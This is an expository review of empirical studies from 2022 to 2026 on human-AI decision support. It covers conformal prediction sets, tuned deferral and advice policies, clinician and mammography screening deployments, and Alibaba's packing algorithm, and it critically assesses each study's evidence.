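The reactions of a few hundred people are too little data to tune a neural network's millions of parameters directly. But a rule for offering help sometimes has only one setting, such as how many options the person sees or how many cases the AI leaves to them. Researchers can try each value with real people and keep the best one, without first writing a formula for how people behave. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups did this or something close to it, leaving the underlying classifier unchanged. Some of their systems let people ignore the AI and others don't, which affects how far an offline estimate can be trusted.

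### A short list instead of a recommendation

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a system that shows people a few possible answers and makes them choose one. With ordinary advice, a person has to judge whether the AI is right. With a list, they only have to judge which of the remaining answers is right. The researchers call the list a *prediction set* and build it by *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a classifier's scores into lists that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate:

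1. The designer sets aside m cases with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. For each of them, the designer records 1 minus the classifier's score for the correct answer. This number is small when the classifier was confident in the right answer.
3. The designer chooses α, the share of new cases on which the list may miss the correct answer, sorts the m numbers from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
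4. For a new case, the list includes every answer for which 1 minus the classifier's score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 120 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 109th smallest number. If that number is 0.97, the list includes every answer the classifier scores at 0.03 or higher. A clear photograph may get a list of one answer and a blurred photograph a list of five. Lowering α makes the lists longer, so they miss the correct answer less often but leave the person with a harder choice.

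Because people can't answer outside the list, their accuracy is a simple product:

Team accuracy = share of lists that contain the correct answer × share of those lists from which people pick it

In the human study, 2,751 people on Prolific gave 194,407 answers, about 71 each. They classified 1,200 distorted photographs, of the same kind that Hemmer and colleagues used, into 16 classes. The researchers worked out every list that any value of α could produce and collected about ten answers for each of the 19,200 combinations of photograph and list. The classifier alone was right on 84.8% of photographs and people alone on 76.0%. If 95% of the lists contain the correct answer, people have to pick it from 80% of the lists that contain it to match their own unaided accuracy, and from just over 89% to match the classifier.

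### Tuning the length of the list

With 120 calibration photographs, there are only 120 possible cut-offs to compare. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez treated the comparison as a *bandit* problem. A bandit algorithm tests the cut-offs, drops those that are clearly worse and uses the remaining trials on the others. It is designed to keep *regret* low, meaning the accuracy lost during the trials compared with using the best cut-off from the start.

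An ordinary bandit algorithm has to try all 120 settings to get one result for each. The researchers' version needs about seven trials, because every shorter list for a photograph is part of every longer one. If a person picks the correct answer from a list of five, the algorithm assumes that they would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it. If they choose wrongly although the correct answer is listed, it assumes that a longer list would not have helped. If the correct answer is missing, it is also missing from every shorter list. One trial of the middle setting therefore gives the result for at least half of the others, and the algorithm repeats the step on the rest. The upper bound on regret grows with the square root of log m, where m is the number of settings, instead of the square root of m. For 120 settings, this makes the bound four or five times smaller if the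 constants are similar.

No experiment can test the assumption directly, because nobody can see the same photograph for the first time with two different lists. Researchers can test the weaker claim that people do better on average with shorter lists when the correct answer is on them. This was true of the participants, except on photographs that were easy at any list length. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also scrambled the stored answers so that the assumption failed on every photograph. One of their algorithms still chose a setting only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

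The algorithms did the tuning offline, running for 1,080 steps at a time on answers people had already given. This is a form of replay evaluation, but it avoids most of the usual weakness of that method, because people gave the stored answers while restricted to the list that the system would have shown them.

The same answers allowed a direct test of a behaviour model. In an earlier version of the system, the same group had chosen α by assuming that people pick from a list according to the multinomial logit, a standard formula for choices among several options. The assumption was plausible, but on real answers the resulting α was clearly less accurate than the values that the bandit algorithms found without such a formula. The researchers published the comparison as a chart, so the exact size of the difference is hard to give.

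### Choosing from the list or outside it

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested a lenient version, because the strict one forces people to choose from a list that may be wrong. The lenient version encouraged people to choose from the list but let them select "Other" and give any of the 16 answers. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive value of α.

To explain this, the researchers compared two counts from the lenient version. People rarely gave the correct answer when the list lacked it, and they did so fewer times than they answered wrongly when the list contained it. This comparison is a little unfair to the lenient version, because some of those wrong answers came from the list, and people can make that mistake under the strict version too. A fairer comparison would count only the times people answered from outside a list that contained the correct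 answer. The overall accuracy figures don't depend on this explanation.

Requiring people to choose from the system's list also makes team accuracy easier to forecast. If people are free to ignore the AI, the designer has to guess f, the function in the team loss, on every case. A strict list fixes f on many cases. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, the system offers a single answer on 50 and is right on 48 of those, and offers several answers on the other 50, with the correct one among them 47 times. Then 48 answers are certain to be right and five are certain to be wrong. If the designer expects people to pick correctly from 85% of the 47 lists that contain the right answer and they manage only 75%, team accuracy will be about 83% instead of 88%, so a ten-point error in the guess about people changes the forecast by less than five points.

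Trust also matters much less. In the worked example at the start, people reacted to the AI's mistakes by following it less often, which they can't do here. A forecast can still fail if people lose interest or pick the first option without looking, but there are fewer ways for it to fail.

The restriction does harm when the classifier is badly wrong. A doctor who recognises the unpigmented melanoma in the example of Madras and colleagues could not enter that diagnosis if the list left it out. The share of such cases stays near α only if new cases resemble the calibration set. If a hospital starts to see a different mix of patients, the lists may miss the correct answer far more often, and nobody using the system can correct them. Under the lenient version, the designer could at least see that something had changed if people chose "Other" more often. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their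 system to the automated controls that stop a pilot from taking certain actions, but those controls block actions that are dangerous in themselves, while a prediction set blocks answers that a classifier rates as unlikely. The study cost £7,150 and included no domain experts. The researchers call for tests with people such as doctors, who would have more knowledge that the system could stop them from using.

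### Fewer moves in a wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier prediction-set systems as achieving complementarity and ask whether the approach also works when each decision affects the next. Participants played a game of fighting a forest fire on a ten-by-ten grid. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the others may spread fire to their neighbours. A burning tile goes out by itself after three turns, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

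The AI agent had learned by reinforcement learning to estimate the long-run value of putting out each tile. The researchers trained it to play well alone and then built the restriction around it. They rescaled its estimates so that the best move on each turn has the value 1 and the worst has the value 0. A tile stays available to the player if:

value of the tile + W ≥ value of the best tile − ε

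W is a small random amount, added so that results change gradually as ε changes. When ε is 0.1, a tile valued at 0.95 is available and one valued at 0.7 isn't. When ε is 0, the player nearly always has to make the AI's preferred move, and when ε is 1 they can choose any burning tile. Because the settings include both extremes, the best setting can't do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, as long as the designers identify it correctly. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether some setting in between does better than both.

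On Prolific, 1,600 people played ten games each. At the best setting, the restricted players' reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing freely and 2.31% higher than the AI's. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later losses counting slightly less, so these percentages are roughly reductions in damage. If people alone lost 30 tiles per game, the AI would lose about 21.6 and the restricted players about 21.1. Nearly all of the improvement came from making people play more like the AI, and the complementarity, or gain over the AI alone, is about half a tile per game in this example.

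That half tile is probably an overestimate. The researchers tried more than 40 values of ε, with a few hundred games for each, and measured the gain at the value that did best, so some of that value's lead will be luck. The difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = .01) for games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, but the researchers chose that range from the same data and did not test the chosen setting on new participants. Each participant also played at several values of ε, so nobody had a chance to get used to one level of restriction.

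The agent had the full state of the game, so the players had no private information to add. At such a low ε, they could choose only among moves that the agent rated as nearly equal, and they apparently chose slightly better than it did.

The researchers also wrote a bandit algorithm for finding ε. It plays games at the midpoint of each interval of values, discards intervals whose results are far from the best, and halves the rest. Its guarantee relies on a proof that limits how fast the average reward can change with ε. With the study's settings, that limit is more than a million points per unit of ε, which is too high to be useful in a game with only 100 tiles, so the researchers used 150 instead. As with the lists, the algorithm ran on recorded results. In one illustrated run it had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played, so tuning the system live with that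 budget would have required a larger study.

### Dividing a matching task

A hospital clerk who assigns patients to appointments makes linked decisions, because each patient takes a place that another might have used. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) divides such a task between an algorithm and a person. Its system, CoMatch, makes the assignments in which it is most confident, choosing them together to maximize their total confidence, and leaves the other b patients to the person. As in the wildfire game, the settings range from the algorithm doing everything (b = 0) to the person doing everything.

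Each task had 20 invented patients and ten half-day slots with two places each, and the aim was to maximise the number of patients who would turn up. Participants had two minutes per task. They saw a grid of the true attendance probabilities, in which darker green meant that a patient was more likely to attend at that time. The algorithm had only the average probabilities for each of three types of patient, because the researchers wanted to imitate a situation in which people know more than the system. Participants saw only the patients left to them, not the algorithm's assignments, so the experiment could not record how people react to an algorithm's choices.

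The 800 participants completed 6,400 tasks, with b between 5 and 20. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then ran a standard bandit algorithm on the recorded results, and it settled on b = 18 as the best division, which gave the algorithm two of the 20 patients. People alone did better than the algorithm alone, and the combination did better than either. The researchers published the sizes of these gains as charts.

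The best division depended on the person. The 40% of participants with the best results did best when they made all the assignments themselves. The best value of b was 15 for the middle 20% and 18 for the bottom 40%, even though weaker players should need more help. The bottom group's value was high because of how the researchers handled unfinished work. If participants ran out of time, the researchers put the remaining patients into free slots at random, which was not much worse than what this group did themselves. When the researchers instead left those patients unassigned and gave no credit for them, the best value for this group fell to 10.

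CoMatch seems to have helped mainly by shortening the job for people who would otherwise have run out of time. In a pilot with a limit of 90 seconds, so many people failed to finish that the researchers extended the limit to two minutes. Participants who finished every task came close to the best possible result even with all 20 patients to match, so a longer limit might have removed CoMatch's advantage. The participants' better information was also a set of numbers that the computer had calculated and coloured in, and with those numbers the algorithm could have solved the whole task exactly. The design is meant to represent things a clerk might know, such as that a patient has no car on Mondays, but a real clerk would have to weigh them without a coloured grid.

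### Advice only when it should help

In the remaining systems, people make the final decision and can ignore the AI. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, kept the advice fixed and learned when to give it. Participants estimated how likely a criminal defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each person first made an estimate alone. A policy then compared it with an algorithm's estimate and determined whether to show the algorithm's estimate. The person could then revise their own.

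Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without advice in an earlier experiment. The policy learned to give advice in cases where the algorithm's estimate had been closer to the outcome than the person's, which made up 33.3% of the earlier data. To prepare the policy for new people, Noti and Chen added slightly altered defendants and simulated estimates to the data.

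They then recruited 1,096 new people on Mechanical Turk, who judged 50 defendants each. In the "ideal" arm, the program used the real outcomes to give advice exactly when the algorithm was closer. The quadratic score in the table is 1 minus the squared error and the linear score is 1 minus the error, so higher is better in both. The third column gives the share of cases in which the program was right to advise or stay silent.

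| Arm | Participants | Right choice to advise or not | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 258 | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Advice every time | 220 | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Advice at random times | 200 | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Learned policy | 218 | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Ideal policy | 200 | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 |
| Algorithm alone | – | – | about 0.80 | about 0.60 |

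The learned policy transferred well to live use. The algorithm's estimates were closer than the new participants' first estimates in 37.5% of cases, and the policy gave advice in 37.0%. People did significantly better on both scores with the policy than with constant advice.

Participants with Noti and Chen's learned policy beat the algorithm on the linear score but not on the quadratic score. The quadratic score deserves more weight because the linear one rewards people for exaggerating. About a third of the defendants in the test broke their terms, so someone who predicted a 0% risk for every defendant would get a linear score of about 0.67, higher than the ideal arm. The same strategy would also get 0.67 on the quadratic score, but that is below every arm in the table. Judged by the quadratic score, the learned policy improved the team but did not achieve complementarity. The ideal policy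 achieved it on both scores, so a better rule could have improved the team further.

The policy counted the algorithm as better than the person whenever the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome, which was 0 if the defendant kept to their terms and 1 if they broke them. Most defendants kept to their terms, so the lower estimate was usually closer. The policy may therefore have learned to give advice mainly when the algorithm's risk estimate was lower than the person's. The error rates are consistent with this. When the researchers treated estimates above 30% as "high risk", people with the learned policy wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% for people who always got advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%, so a judge might not regard the policy as an improvement.

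Participants reacted to the policy in a way that its training data could not have shown. When their own estimate differed from the algorithm's, people advised by the policy copied the algorithm's figure exactly 74% of the time, compared with 31% for people who always got it. In the arm with random timing, people who happened to get advice less often were also more likely to follow it (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suggest that people get used to constant advice and start to discount it, though they note that the experiment doesn't separate this from other differences between the arms. If the effect is real, an offline estimate based on how people respond to constant advice would underestimate the benefit of any system that gives advice selectively. Most of the reactions described in earlier sections reduced the forecast gain, but this one would increase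 it.

Constant advice also changed people's first estimates. Participants who always saw the algorithm's figure almost stopped estimating the risk at 0%, a value that the algorithm never gave. People without advice chose 0% in 10.5% of their estimates, and were more accurate than usual when they did. With the learned policy the share was 11.0%, so people kept using their own judgement in these cases.

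### Recommendations aimed at people's mistakes

Noti and Chen's algorithm gave the same estimate whoever was asking. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, also changed what the algorithm recommends. Their algorithm can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it, or stay silent. They describe each person by two things: the decision A that they would make without a recommendation, and whether they would comply with one. If R is the recommendation, then:

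Final decision = R if the algorithm gives a recommendation and the person complies, otherwise A

The formula assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the algorithm recommends. It implies that a recommendation has an effect only if the person would otherwise have decided differently and is willing to follow it. The best recommendation rule therefore depends less on which applicants are good than on which ones people misjudge and would accept help with.

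McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a recommendation rule into two parts. The *triage effect* is the result if people followed every recommendation and otherwise decided as they did before the algorithm existed. Designers can calculate it from records of unaided decisions, and it corresponds to what replay evaluation measures under deferral. The *response effect* is whatever people's reactions add to or subtract from that result, including sensible overrides, refusals of good advice, and changes in how carefully people decide when the algorithm makes no recommendation. Those records don't contain the response effect, which can change whenever the rule does. For instance, someone may take a hiring recommendation seriously if the algorithm recommends few candidates, but ignore it if the algorithm recommends everybody.

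In an online experiment, participants each made 25 simulated hiring decisions. Researchers randomly assigned them to recommendation algorithms that made different assumptions about when people follow advice. Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement them than with recommendations designed only to be correct. The most effective algorithm assumed that people comply selectively, changing their minds only when they are uncertain. People using it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone.

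That result supports the threshold rule behind the classifier of Mahmood and colleagues. It comes from a different task, and unlike the image experiment, this one also tested algorithms built on rival assumptions about behaviour. The experimenters could score each rule exactly because they knew every applicant's true ability, whereas an employer would know only how the people it hired turned out.

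### A policy for each user

A single policy for everyone ignores differences between people, and a policy fitted to old records needs records of the right kind. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses logged sessions to train policies that choose which form of support to give at each point. People who worked with the optimised policies were consistently more accurate, but policies meant to help people learn about the subject succeeded only in specific instances. Objectives such as learning seem harder to optimise from stored data than accuracy on the next decision.

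*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no records of the user and learns while the person works. For each new case, it estimates how likely this person is to be wrong with each available form of support. It usually picks the form with the lowest estimate, with some allowance for forms it has tried too rarely to judge. One version bases the estimate on the person's errors on the most similar earlier cases. After every answer, the person learns whether they were right and whether the support was, and Modiste updates its estimates. Of the systems in this section, Modiste tuned itself most fully on live responses, since each answer could change what the same person saw next.

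The researchers first tested Modiste on simulated users with different patterns of skill. Personalized policies did better than a shared one when a user needed different support for different kinds of cases. When one form of support was best for a user for every kind of case, Modiste eventually matched it.

Eighty people then used the tool on two tasks. In one, they identified animals in small photographs, either alone, with a model's prediction or with the consensus of several experts. Bhatt and colleagues degraded photographs of some animals but not others, and did so differently for the model and the experts, so that the model was reliable on deer and cats and the experts on horses and frogs. As a result, the best form of support for each animal was much the same for everybody, so a good common policy should have provided it too.

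The other task, with questions on computer science, US foreign policy, biology and elementary mathematics, was a better test of personal differences because people's knowledge of these subjects does vary. Participants answered either alone or with the answer of an early OpenAI language model. The personal policies typically only matched the best of the simpler alternatives, such as always giving the same support. In the simulations, this had happened only for users whose needs don't vary. Perhaps few participants knew any of the subjects well enough to do better without the model. Or perhaps their needs did vary, but Modiste didn't have enough answers from each of them to learn how. A policy that starts from scratch has to use part of a short session trying support that turns out to be worse, and simulated users can answer far more questions than real ones.

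With 80 people spread over two tasks and several policies, the study could have detected only large differences between policies. If each participant worked under one policy, most policies would have had about ten users or fewer. A personal policy also has to beat always showing the AI's answer, which is already the best policy if the AI is better than the user on every subject.

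## Clinicians and warehouse workers, 2022–2026

Most of the live evidence on team-trained systems comes from crowd workers and students, who usually learned the task minutes before they started. People who do a job for a living know more about it, have settled habits, and may react differently when an AI leaves a case to them. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers published results from hospital clinicians deciding on treatments, radiologists reading breast X-rays, and warehouse workers packing parcels.

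The strength of the evidence differs between the studies. In the clinician study, researchers assigned versions of the system at random but had not optimised any of them for the team. In the radiology study, developers had tuned the system's thresholds for the joint result, but each radiologist chose when to use it. Only the warehouse researchers both adapted the algorithm to its users and assigned the work at random.

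### When the AI withholds one diagnosis

Replay evaluation assumes that when an AI withholds its prediction, people handle the case as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tests this assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. Half the clinicians had at least five years of practice, and 95% worked in hospital medicine.

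The patients had acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes need different treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so each case involves three decisions, and the AI can advise on two of them while withholding advice on the third. Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message improved accuracy, but their AI had only one answer per photograph to show or hide.

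Jabbour and colleagues wrote case descriptions of 45 patients from one academic hospital, including each patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record, and their averaged ratings determined the correct diagnoses. The AI, trained on X-rays and patient records, scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more classified the condition as likely.

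Each clinician treated nine of these patients on a computer:

1. The first three cases came without any AI and gave a baseline.
2. The clinicians then learned about the AI, and the researchers randomly assigned 125 of them to see all its scores and 134 to see a version that withheld some.
3. Both groups treated six more patients. In three of these cases, at least one score was on the list of those to withhold.

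When a score was withheld, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Before continuing, they had to confirm that the message gave no information about whether the patient had the condition.

The researchers drew up the list of withheld scores using the true diagnoses, so the study tests how clinicians react to deferral, not how well a learned rule would choose which scores to withhold. The list contained 28 of the AI's 135 predictions for the 45 patients, and nearly all 28 were wrong. The researchers deliberately included about three correct ones because no real rule would be perfect. In the main text they describe the list as covering every wrong prediction, but the appendix gives the accuracy of the other 107 as 91%, so about ten wrong ones must have stayed on display. The main results cover only decisions about the 28 listed predictions.

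| Decisions about the 28 listed predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 points (p < .001). A replay would assume the no-AI accuracy of 62% for every withheld prediction, so it would forecast that withholding predictions recovers all 12 points. The clinicians recovered five, and even that gain is uncertain because the researchers compared each AI group with the baseline but not with the other.

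The remaining seven-point shortfall in accuracy was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was (p < .05). Accuracy changed less than missed treatments did because it also counts the other kind of error, which did not get worse. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a ten-point fall in diagnostic accuracy, so they could easily have missed a real fall of seven points, and the lack of significance doesn't mean that accuracy returned to normal.

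The percentages are estimates from three separate statistical models, which allow for differences between clinicians and between patients, and they aren't exactly consistent. If clinicians are right about 58% of patients with a condition and 59% of those without it, their overall accuracy must be between 58% and 59%, but the estimate is 55%. The direction of each change is more reliable than its exact size.

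Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce missed treatments. Out of 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians would have missed about 31 with no AI, 41 when shown the wrong prediction and 42 when the prediction was withheld. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in this condition.

### Why more patients went untreated

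Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may take a missing score to mean that the patient doesn't have the condition, despite the instructions. Or they may think first of the conditions that do have a score, so that a heart failure score of 85 draws their attention away from pneumonia, which has no score.

Both explanations imply that clinicians would treat the withheld condition less often in all patients, including those who didn't have it. Needless treatments should then have fallen below the baseline, but they stayed almost the same (41% against 40%). The clinicians seem to have become worse at telling which patients needed the treatment, as well as more reluctant to give it. However, the estimates for needless treatment are very imprecise, with intervals from about 19% to 68%, so there could still have been a modest fall. False positive diagnoses did fall slightly below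 the baseline.

The message may also have made the cases seem harder. The clinicians' average difficulty rating, on a four-point scale, was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all scores shown and 1.27 with some withheld. Bondi and colleagues suspected that the message in their own study made participants concentrate harder. If the same happened here, it did not improve the clinicians' decisions.

One weakness of the design is that the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or impatience may have contributed to the difference between the baseline and the other two columns. The order can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, who worked through the survey in the same sequence. The survey also took only about 20 minutes, for a $50 gift card, and no real patient depended on the answers.

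The researchers then split the clinicians by whether they had used a clinical decision support tool before, and by profession. They treated these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them for significance.

| Group | Clinicians | Accuracy, no AI | Accuracy, prediction shown | Accuracy, prediction withheld | Missed treatments, no AI | Missed treatments, prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
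| Had used such a tool | 78 | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 37% |
| Had not | 181 | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% |
| Physicians | 191 | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 43% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | 66 | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 41% |

Clinicians who had used a tool before recovered fully when the AI withheld its wrong predictions, while the others hardly recovered. Experienced users may know that a missing prediction isn't evidence either way. They were also older, more often male and more often physicians, so another difference between the groups could be responsible. Being a physician probably doesn't explain the result, because physicians as a group recovered only two points.

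There are two other reasons for caution. First, the question was about "a clinical decision support tool" and did not mention AI, and 30 of the 78 who said yes had used one rarely or never. Second, the experienced group missed more treatments to begin with, which partly explains why its rate rose much less. With predictions withheld, the two groups' rates were only six points apart (37% and 43%).

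If experience does help, training might too, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest teaching clinicians to keep deferred conditions in mind. In practice, a rule for hiding predictions would also have to work without the true diagnoses, so it would sometimes withhold correct predictions, which help people. The study provides little evidence about how much harm that would do. Suppose withholding a wrong prediction gains five points, as it did here, and withholding a correct one loses ten. The rule would then help overall only if more than two-thirds of the predictions it withheld were wrong.

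### Decision referral in German breast screening

A rule that had to work without the true diagnoses went into use in Germany's national breast-screening programme. Two radiologists there independently read each woman's X-rays, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests.

The AI system came from the Berlin company Vara. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes its method as *decision referral*. This is a form of deferral with two thresholds, like the rule for the Serengeti photographs. The AI classifies examinations that score below the lower threshold as normal and those above the higher one as suspicious, and radiologists decide the rest.

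Leibig and colleagues trained the classifier in the standard way, on images with known outcomes. They then optimised the hand-over rule for the team, using replay to look for the thresholds that found the most cancers without more false alarms.

They tested the combination on examinations from two screening sites that had contributed no training data. Single radiologists had caught 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The AI alone did worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%. The simulated combination beat the radiologists by 2.6 percentage points on cancers and 1.0 point on healthy women, so it achieved complementarity in simulation. The AI would have cleared 63% of the examinations itself.

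This forecast assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification. Leibig and colleagues made this assumption to avoid guessing how people and the AI would interact.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists who opened an examination in the AI viewer got two kinds of help. The viewer tagged examinations as "normal" in the worklist if the AI rated them clear with high confidence. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it suspicious with high confidence, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Vara had tuned the AI's thresholds for deferral but used them only to give advice, and the radiologists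 made every decision.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, which is not a clear difference.

### How far to trust the screening result

The adjustment matters because assignment was not random. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and an examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. The AI had classified 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so the AI group had a larger share of easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting examinations so that both groups had the same mix of AI classifications and radiologists.

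Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and they recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in cancers found and turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Adjusting is right, since an AI group full of easy cases should contain fewer cancers. But a result that depends so much on the adjustment is weaker than a similar result from a randomised trial.

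The researchers also ran a check in which the AI should have had no effect. The measured difference was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias about two-thirds as large as the study's estimated effect is still possible.

Evidence from the safety net depends less on comparing the two groups. The viewer showed 2,233 alerts, always after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers without the alerts, so 204 is an upper limit on what the alerts added. Three earlier prospective studies that Eisemann and colleagues cite also reported that radiologists found more cancers with AI, but their results on recall rates differed.

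The offline forecast was based on radiologists accepting every alert. In live use they accepted only 48%, but the gain in cancers found was still larger than forecast. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the forecast covered a single radiologist and included only cancers that the screening programme had already detected. A cancer that both readers had missed could therefore count as a gain in live use but not in the forecast.

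The "normal" tags could have had the opposite effect by making radiologists less attentive. Among the examinations that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, where nobody saw the tags. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. But radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with normal classifications (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest careless reading. Chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain the gap in cancers found, since there were only 45 such cancers in all and the counts are unadjusted. Even if the gap is real, 16 fewer cancers is a small loss compared with the number found after radiologists accepted alerts.

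The study also did not establish how much time radiologists saved. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 on untagged ones and 99 on those with an alert. But the researchers could time only the AI group, and clear examinations are probably quicker to read even without a tag.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI classified as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. This estimate is another replay, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well without the easy ones in their workload, which the study did not test. Pesenti and colleagues found that lay people's accuracy changed with the mix of cases, although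 radiologists who spend years looking for rare cancers may adapt better.

About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Invasive cancers increased by 7.8%, with an interval from −4.3% to 21.3%. Some early cancers never become dangerous, so the health benefit may be smaller than the increase in detection. Vara, which had a large stake in the outcome, paid for the 2022 study, and two of its employees, Bunk and Leibig, worked on both studies.

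A hand-over rule based on thresholds also needs maintenance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The system's inputs differed from those in the earlier, retrospective data, so the researchers had to recalibrate its thresholds. Their estimate that the AI could replace the second reader, cut reading time by 32% and raise detection by 17.7% came from a simulation, so it relies on the same assumption about how radiologists would behave as the forecast by Leibig and colleagues.

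### A packing algorithm that expects workers to disobey

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. It tries to minimize wasted space, which can leave workers with a tight arrangement of awkward items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from the instructions on 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box, and that doing so slowed them down.

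The researchers distinguish two reasons for disobeying. In an *information deviation*, the worker knows something that the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't or doesn't want to carry out a complicated instruction exactly. A designer who saw only the deviations might try to make workers comply. Sun and colleagues changed the instructions:

1. A machine-learning model predicts, for each package, whether the worker is likely to switch to a larger box.
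2. The packages where a switch is likely become "targeted packages".
3. For these, the new algorithm adjusts the instruction in advance, prescribing a larger box.

The prediction model in the first step is a behaviour model. Vodrahalli and colleagues used their behaviour model to make advice more persuasive. The packing algorithm instead adapts to the worker, so it avoids the objection that it misleads its users.

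The live test ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned each order to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. The original algorithm is equivalent to a standard model because it optimises the packing as if workers always followed its instructions. On the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the original algorithm and 23.8% with the new one. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%.

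Packing time is the more informative of the two results, because a system that prescribes what workers were going to do anyway will reduce deviations almost by definition, whether or not the work goes better. The fall in packing time shows that workers benefited. The drop in switching was also fairly modest, as workers still took a larger box than instructed for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages. Either the model often misjudged which box they wanted, or some workers prefer extra room whatever the instructions are.

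The experiment was far longer than any of the laboratory studies. Workers packed more than 1,000 boxes each on average, so any initial reaction to an unfamiliar system would have had time to wear off.

The researchers randomised orders, not workers, so the same person could pack for both algorithms, which removes differences between workers from the comparison. This design also hides one possible benefit. If sensible instructions on difficult packages made workers trust the algorithm more, they would also follow the original algorithm's instructions more often, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Testing for this would require an experiment that assigned each warehouse to one algorithm.

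Prescribing larger boxes adds to material costs, because many of the targeted packages would otherwise have gone out in the smaller box. With the original algorithm, workers did not switch boxes for about 70% of them. In *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from the business school where Zhang works, Miller (2020) acknowledges that spending on box material may rise, but reports that the time saved is worth more than the extra material and that Alibaba could save over $2.6 million a year.

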